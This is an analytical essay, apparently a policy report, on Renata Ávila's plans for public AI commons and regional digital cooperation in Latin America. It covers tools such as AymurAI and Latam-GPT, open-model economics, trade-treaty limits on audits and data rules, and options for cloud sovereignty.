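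Ávila said the Open Knowledge Foundation chose partners with few staff, old software and unreliable internet because most commercial AI is built for the opposite conditions. The Foundation reports that in the public data pilot, someone who knew Uruguay's energy figures had to explain, for instance, whether "import" included electricity that only passed through the country. A general course on writing prompts would not have taught that distinction.

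By September 2026 the labs had produced a training course on AI in conflict resolution and several published accounts of the work, but no measured results. Ávila told Little and Tsika that the four pilots would show whether the method could scale. The pilots depend on a grant from an American philanthropy, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rather than the public money proposed in the article.

### AymurAI in the courts

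A more developed example comes from Argentina. Courts there publish few rulings on gender-based violence, partly because a clerk has to remove the names first. DataGénero, a feminist data group, built AymurAI with a criminal court in Buenos Aires to speed this up. It received support through the research network of Ávila's <A+> Alliance, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

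When a clerk loads a ruling into AymurAI, the program marks the names and other personal details it finds. The clerk corrects the marks and downloads an anonymous copy. A second function picks out facts about the case and adds them as a row in a dataset after the clerk has checked them. The city of Buenos Aires' judiciary approved the tool in September 2025 and now runs it from its own server, according to the *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026) by the Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires. A presenter told the judiciary's AI committee that courts in Chubut, Entre Ríos, Misiones and Chile were also using it. DataGénero's director, Ivana Feldfeber, told the Open Knowledge Foundation that two graphics cards are enough to run useful models.

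AymurAI is good evidence that a small team can give courts a working tool without sending sensitive files to a foreign company. It doesn't need a leading model because its task is narrow and a human checks every document. Its weakness is upkeep, because users with problems write to DataGénero, which had four full-time staff when Feldfeber gave the interview. *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, 2025) records Juan Corvalán's argument at the committee's meeting that whether a tool can last and grow matters more than whether it is free. Corvalán, a guest from the prosecution service, was presenting his own platform.

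The tool also succeeded with ordinary openness, which put courts under no obligation to DataGénero. Feldfeber accepts that others may copy it without credit, and prefers that to governments relying on companies.

### The case for open source alone

That is close to the rival view that open source itself spreads power. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argues in *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), her account of the same summit for Mozilla, that open source "has to win". She writes that open systems let people build, share and inspect AI together rather than rent it from a few companies. She wants governments to promote and buy open source, and she criticises the summit for avoiding the question of market concentration. Mozilla is not hostile to reciprocity, since its foundation commissioned Tarkowski's study and helped develop NOODL.

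Chandrasekhar and Ávila themselves cite the best number for this view, an estimate that choosing open models over closed ones could have saved users $24.8 billion a year. It comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, in which the economists Nagle and Yue (2025) used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that handles just under 1 per cent of paid access to language models. Closed models had about 80 per cent of the use there and cost six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. Switching would have saved those customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Scaling this up to a world market of $35.1 billion gave the $24.8 billion estimate, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

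These savings are hypothetical. Customers may have had reasons for their choices that test scores don't measure, such as trust in a supplier or the cost of switching, and a sample of under 1 per cent may not represent the rest of the market. Nagle and Yue also count any model with downloadable weights as open, so the savings don't depend on a commons, a levy or a reciprocal licence. But most customers stayed with closed models even when a better and cheaper open one was available, so publishing the weights is not enough to change who holds the market. The kind of literacy Ávila describes might help if it gives a ministry the confidence to switch.

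### Chinese models and the missing compute

In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading American ones. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that tells people how to renew a licence, but it matters more to a security team defending a ministry against attackers who have the newest models.

A city that downloads a Chinese model is safer than one that rents an American model, and it can hire any local firm to adapt its copy. But it still depends on a foreign company for new versions, and its copy will gradually become outdated if that company stops publishing them. The city also has no say over the training data or how the model treats politically sensitive subjects. Ávila already counted China among the dominant powers in 2018, so she could hardly call this technological sovereignty. Still, a downloadable model gives a government a credible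 alternative when it negotiates with an American supplier, which is useful even without a commons.

A downloaded model also needs compute. AymurAI can run on very little, but a large model that serves a whole country cannot, and none of the article's remedies would provide enough by itself. Paying maintainers keeps software working and digitising archives improves the data, but neither provides compute. A reciprocal licence could bring in some, since the two writers mention shared infrastructure as a possible form of payment, but the community would then depend on the company it was bargaining with. Gimpel and Taneja report calls at the summit for investment in decentralised computing and for smaller models that need less compute.

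Chandrasekhar and Ávila propose that governments should treat their AI commons as critical infrastructure and pool their resources across borders. They do not estimate how much compute that would take or what it would cost.

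## Her plan for regional cooperation in Latin America

Few governments in the region could pay for their own AI stack, so Ávila wants them to act together. She explained how in an October 2022 working paper published by Fundación Carolina, a Spanish body that promotes cooperation with Latin America, and the Spanish charity Oxfam Intermón. The paper covers digital policy as a whole, including AI, undersea cables and schools.

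### What the region had already built

She starts with precedents to show that the region once led in this field. Brazil's savings on software licences and Uruguay's Plan Ceibal are the best known. Ávila adds that communities, companies and public bodies together translated the Firefox browser into more than fifty indigenous languages in under a decade. Argentina put Huayra, a free operating system, on more than three million computers. Argentina and Brazil also led a campaign at the World Trade Organization and the UN's intellectual property agency for rules that would favour poorer countries.

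Most of these efforts depended on whichever government was in power. Ávila thinks Brazil's savings would probably have grown more than tenfold since 2006 if the programme had continued. That would be over €7.5 billion a year, but she shows no calculation. Plan Ceibal is the important exception, since it outlived changes of governing party in 2020 and 2025. Perhaps it lasted because any family with a child at school would notice if the laptops stopped coming, whereas few voters know what operating system a ministry uses.

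### Three groups of countries

Ávila sorts the region's countries into three groups by measures such as research spending, scientific education, investment and the ability to keep skilled people. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay lead. She thinks they could make most of the technology they need if a foreign power cut them off, though less efficiently and at a higher cost. A mixed middle group includes Bolivia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Venezuela. The last group is Paraguay and the rest of Central America and the Caribbean, including Guatemala, which she describes as totally dependent on foreign companies and governments.

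Regional cooperation can easily leave out the poorest countries. Ávila cites BELLA and EllaLink, two projects that improved data links with Europe. They helped Chile share astronomical observations and Brazil take part in particle physics, while the poorest countries had to wait for benefits. During the pandemic, the leading countries published their own open data, but Central America's regional body relied on Meta for its information channel, which covered more than seven countries. A shared system designed around Brazil's needs would repeat this pattern, so she wants one that also trains officials and adapts software for countries with few engineers.

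### What the governments would share

She describes the institutions in a part of the paper that she labels a utopian scenario and writes as though it had already happened. In it, each country has its own secure data storage, supplemented by a Latin American cloud, and a federated data system connects the national stores. In such a system, Honduras could keep its rainfall records on its own servers, and a forecaster in Guatemala could query them through a common format without the whole collection moving to a foreign company's data centre.

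A South-South agency would fund green technology and exchange it with Africa and Asia. Public-sector specialists would move between countries to share their knowledge. Competition authorities would jointly look for monopolistic practices across the region, and a team of diplomats would renegotiate treaties for the whole region.

Ávila says that every part of this is feasible for the region as a whole, but she doesn't specify the cloud's size, operator or budget. She also wants everything the agency funds to go straight into the public domain. A ministry in Paraguay could then copy it immediately, but so could Google, a problem she and Chandrasekhar try to solve in 2026 with reciprocal terms.

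A small version of this cooperation now exists. Abrelatam's *La IA y los datos abiertos en América Latina* (2026), the programme entry for an October conference session, describes how Uruguay and Brazil share the open-source connector from the Foundation's public data pilots. They can compare how they installed it and learn from each other's difficulties. Both countries are in her leading group, so getting it working in Honduras would be a harder test.

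### Political will and regional institutions

The first of the four obstacles she identifies is a lack of political will. Governments have to take a risk on a plan that sounds unrealistic, and she thinks they are too prone to imitate richer countries. In 2022 she was hopeful because she expected left-wing leaders to govern all of the region's large economies by the end of the year and to overlap in office for several years.

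Lula did win in Brazil that October, but the allied governments overlapped only briefly. Argentina elected Javier Milei, a free-market libertarian, in 2023, and Chile elected the conservative José Antonio Kast in 2025. Her plan is fragile for the same reason her precedents were, because it needs allies in power everywhere at once.

Weak regional institutions are her next obstacle. She placed her hopes in UNASUR, a union of South American states, and CELAC, a wider forum that includes Central America and the Caribbean. UNASUR had already failed at a similar project. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, recalls its 2009 plan for a fibre-optic network that would send less of South America's internet traffic through the United States. Nobody built the network, and UNASUR collapsed in 2019. Brazil rejoined both bodies in 2023, but at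 CELAC's 2025 summit Argentina, Paraguay and Nicaragua would not support the final declaration.

Governments have found it easier to agree on AI when agreement requires little of them. Ministers and officials adopted a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in 2023 and another in Montevideo in 2024, with a roadmap for joint work. Neither declaration is binding or creates a shared cloud.

University networks have lasted better. RedCLARA has connected the region's academic networks since the early 2000s, through many changes of government. In RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Álvaro Soto, director of Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, argues for this kind of cooperation. Ávila also wants universities, libraries, cooperatives and associations of towns to take part. Given what happened to UNASUR, it might be better to start with these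 groups than with presidents.

### Who would pay for it

Ávila calls for an unprecedented investment but does not say how much. In her scenario, the money comes from governments, companies and the countries that have polluted the most. She expects a single digital market to create jobs and widen the tax base later. She is wary of ordinary development aid because its rules limit what a country can try and often secure contracts for the donor's own experts.

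The region does have its own lender, CAF, a development bank owned largely by Latin American and Caribbean governments. But the countries with money need their neighbours less. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan projects spending of about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years. Without Brazil there would be very little to share, but Ávila doesn't explain why Brazilian taxpayers should put some of that money into a cloud for Paraguay.

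### How a treaty can block a policy

She considers trade treaties the hardest obstacle, because a company that loses business through a new policy can start an expensive international dispute. Among the leading countries in her plan, Mexico and Chile have the least freedom to adopt new policies. Central America also accepted strict intellectual property rules in its trade agreement with the United States.

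Ávila's plan calls for systems that outsiders can audit in full, but Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids a government to demand source code from another member's company as a condition of selling the software. Mexico, for example, could not make US and Canadian companies give a public auditor the source code of their credit-scoring software, to check for discrimination against women, before they sell it. A regulator may still ask for the code in a specific investigation, but it would need grounds to open one, and a woman who has been refused a loan can't tell from her own case whether the software treats women worse.

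The same chapter leaves governments more freedom than Ávila suggests. It exempts government procurement and government-held information, so a Mexican ministry can refuse to buy software unless it sees the code, and the tax office can keep its records in Mexico or in a Latin American cloud. But Mexico can't make a private retailer store its data in the country. Separate rules in the agreement also limit how far Mexico can favour local suppliers in large public contracts. Overall, the agreement is a much bigger barrier to regulating private firms than to governments running their own systems. Brazil has more freedom than Mexico because it has no free trade agreement with the United States.

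### The deals of 2025 and 2026

Newer agreements support her worry that countries will bargain separately. In November 2025 the White House announced frameworks for trade deals with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala, all of which wanted relief from American tariffs. Argentina agreed to recognise the United States as a safe destination for personal data, and Guatemala agreed not to impose a digital services tax. Ávila's plan relies on local taxes on technology companies to pay for public programmes, so Guatemala gave up one of the taxes she had in mind.

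Chandrasekhar and Ávila themselves point to three other deals, between the United States and India, the United States and Indonesia, and the European Union and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. They argue that such deals make countries change their laws to suit commercial digital services, with no real commitment to transfer technology in return. The European deal, which the two sides signed in January 2026, fits this description least. In 2022 Ávila called its intellectual property terms much more relaxed than those Europe agreed with Central America, though strict on trade secrets.

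The two writers also criticise Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure critical minerals and cooperate on AI infrastructure, which India has joined. They see it as a stark example of poorer countries offering their resources and territory so that others can expand AI. In ALAI's *Pax Silica nueva estrategia de guerra* (2026), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov lists eight partners, none of them Latin American. He thinks the region is becoming a host for the physical parts of AI, supplying land, energy and permits. His example is Stargate Argentina, a data centre project of up to $25 billion that OpenAI and a local energy company agreed to explore in 2025. Argentina would get the building, but foreign companies would keep control of the models and the cloud.

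Minerals could in principle improve these terms. Ávila notes that Argentina, Bolivia and Chile have more than half of the world's lithium and suggests that they coordinate their sales instead of competing. She also says that Mexico has the largest reserves, which is wrong. But lithium goes mainly into batteries, so a joint price would put pressure on carmakers long before it affected AI companies. Australia also mines large amounts, and lithium prices fell by more than 80 per cent between late 2022 and 2024. Ávila also warns that rapid lithium mining damages water supplies and leaves little for nearby communities, so a government that used lithium as leverage would have to answer to those communities too.

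### Europe as ally and rule-maker

Ávila wants Europe to be the plan's main outside partner, but on different terms. She argues that Europe now treats Latin America as a customer for its services and a recipient of its rules. Brazil, Panama and Barbados modelled their privacy laws partly on Europe's. The European Commission alone decides whether another country protects personal data well enough to receive it freely from Europe, a practice Ávila calls undeniably colonial. To meet Europe's standards, poorer countries have to pay for regulators and lawyers without the large market that helps Europe bear the cost.

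The complaint about cost is fair, but "colonial" is harder to defend. A country is entitled to decide where its citizens' data can go, and Ávila wants Latin American governments to have the same power. Brazil has since used that power. In January 2026, it and the European Union assessed and recognised each other's data protection. A region that negotiated as a group could ask for the same mutual recognition, but Honduras alone probably could not.

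### Latam-GPT as a test

The closest thing to a regional AI project is Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America that CENIA leads. It shows what cooperation can achieve with little money, but Ávila did not propose it. Her 2022 paper does not call for a regional language model, and her March 2026 article, published weeks after Latam-GPT's launch, does not mention it. She does not seem to have commented on it publicly.

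Rivero counts 15 countries, more than 200 collaborators and 2.6 million documents. The partners started with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and continued training it on regional text. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) puts the cost at $550,000, mostly from CENIA and CAF, a figure that probably leaves out much of the partners' own labour. CENIA trained the first version on Amazon's cloud and plans to train later ones on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

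CENIA released LatamGPT's weights in June without test results, so Vladimir Araujo, a language model researcher, ran his own tests. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026), he compared LatamGPT with Meta's chat version of the same Llama model and with Gemma 4, a newer Google model less than half LatamGPT's size. The figures are percentages of correct answers in Spanish.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 |
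|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, regional culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Trueque, regional culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, general knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

Latam-GPT's gain over Llama on CHOCLO is small, but at about 2,000 of nearly 105,000 questions it is unlikely to be chance. However, the Latam-GPT project also made CHOCLO, so the questions may favour material its model was trained on. On Trueque, Latam-GPT leads Llama by only 13 questions out of 500, and Gemma scores well above both. Araujo suspects that the extra training made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge, but he can't confirm this without a copy of the model from before the final stage of training.

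That risk comes with the method, and other regions have tried to limit it. *SEA-LION*, a family of models for Southeast Asia, is also built on foreign models, most recently Nvidia's. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a training mix that favours worked reasoning, code and parallel translations over general web text, to preserve the base model's skills.

Latam-GPT addresses a real problem. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 23,000 questions about Latin American culture from Wikipedia articles. Every model they tested did better on similar questions about Spain. But the gap was nearly seven points for a small Llama model and about two for Mistral's largest, so better general models may close much of it without a regional model. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0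 per cent, between two mid-sized general models at 81.5 and 83.9.

Araujo argues in *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026) that the regional data will prove more valuable than the model, because newer models will soon outperform it but can still use good data. This would suit Ávila's plan, since countries could maintain a shared collection in a federated system, adapt a new open-weight model whenever a better one appears, and spend far less on training.

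Latam-GPT's builders still depend on foreign companies. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026) lists the model under Meta's licence, which restricts some uses, so it is open-weight rather than fully open source. It now runs on Microsoft's cloud. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft will supply $250,000 of computing until February 2027, about as much as CAF contributed. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* also questions whether the region can keep funding updates while its best researchers leave for higher pay.

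However, the project has survived a change of government, which many of Ávila's precedents did not. President Boric launched it in February 2026, a month before he handed power to Kast, and CENIA has since released the weights and found a new partner. Less than a year has passed, so it is too soon to call the project safe.

### Acting alone or choosing a larger partner

A national strategy avoids most of these difficulties, because one government can decide and pay. Uruguay has opened a national AI centre that its director compares to the Pasteur Institute. Barrios (2026) reports in *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”* that it plans to develop specialised language models for the country. This makes sense for Uruguay, which has had public digital programmes for almost twenty years. But the centre offers nothing to El Salvador, and if all six leading countries do the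 same as Uruguay, the countries that most need a shared system will have no partners.

Another option is to adapt foreign models cheaply and ally with the companies that make them. *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025), an opinion piece in La Nación, recommends LoRA, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. It also welcomes investment such as Amazon's promised $1.8 billion for data centres in Brazil. Latam-GPT's results strengthen the case for light adaptation, since that model's much heavier training added so little. The alliance is the weak point, because a company that offers a discount in the first year could raise its price by the fifth.

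Governments could also side with one of the two AI powers. Siding with Washington may bring investment and lower tariffs, as Argentina hopes. China offers cheap equipment and strong open-weight models, and Ávila wrote in 2022 that it had shown no ambition to write the region's laws. She would rather the region side with neither, and quotes a proposal for a new non-aligned movement. Americas Quarterly has published a similar argument for digital non-alignment, along with a warning that China's DeepSeek model, though an opportunity, could create dependence. Non-alignment works best for a country that both powers want as a partner. Brazil can probably manage it, but Guatemala has much less choice because the United States is its main export market.

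Finally, a government can rent a cloud that a foreign company runs inside the country. The data stays within its borders, services respond faster, and the provider handles security and repairs. For a small state, this might be the only affordable way to get a modern data centre. Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar at the University of Toronto, objects that technology companies are selling "sovereignty as a service". He told the AI Now Institute that they install a local cloud and tell the government it is now sovereign, although they still own the equipment. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 supports his objection because it lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it.

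Grohmann prefers what Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement calls popular digital sovereignty, in which communities build and control their own technology, with or without the state's help. The movement teaches programming in poor suburbs and runs a service for hiring its members as builders and cleaners. He also praises CoopCycle, a federation of delivery cooperatives in several European cities that share one app and its costs. This resembles Ávila's idea of sharing systems across borders, and it needs no treaty. A tax office would be much harder to run this way because it needs paid engineers on call every night.
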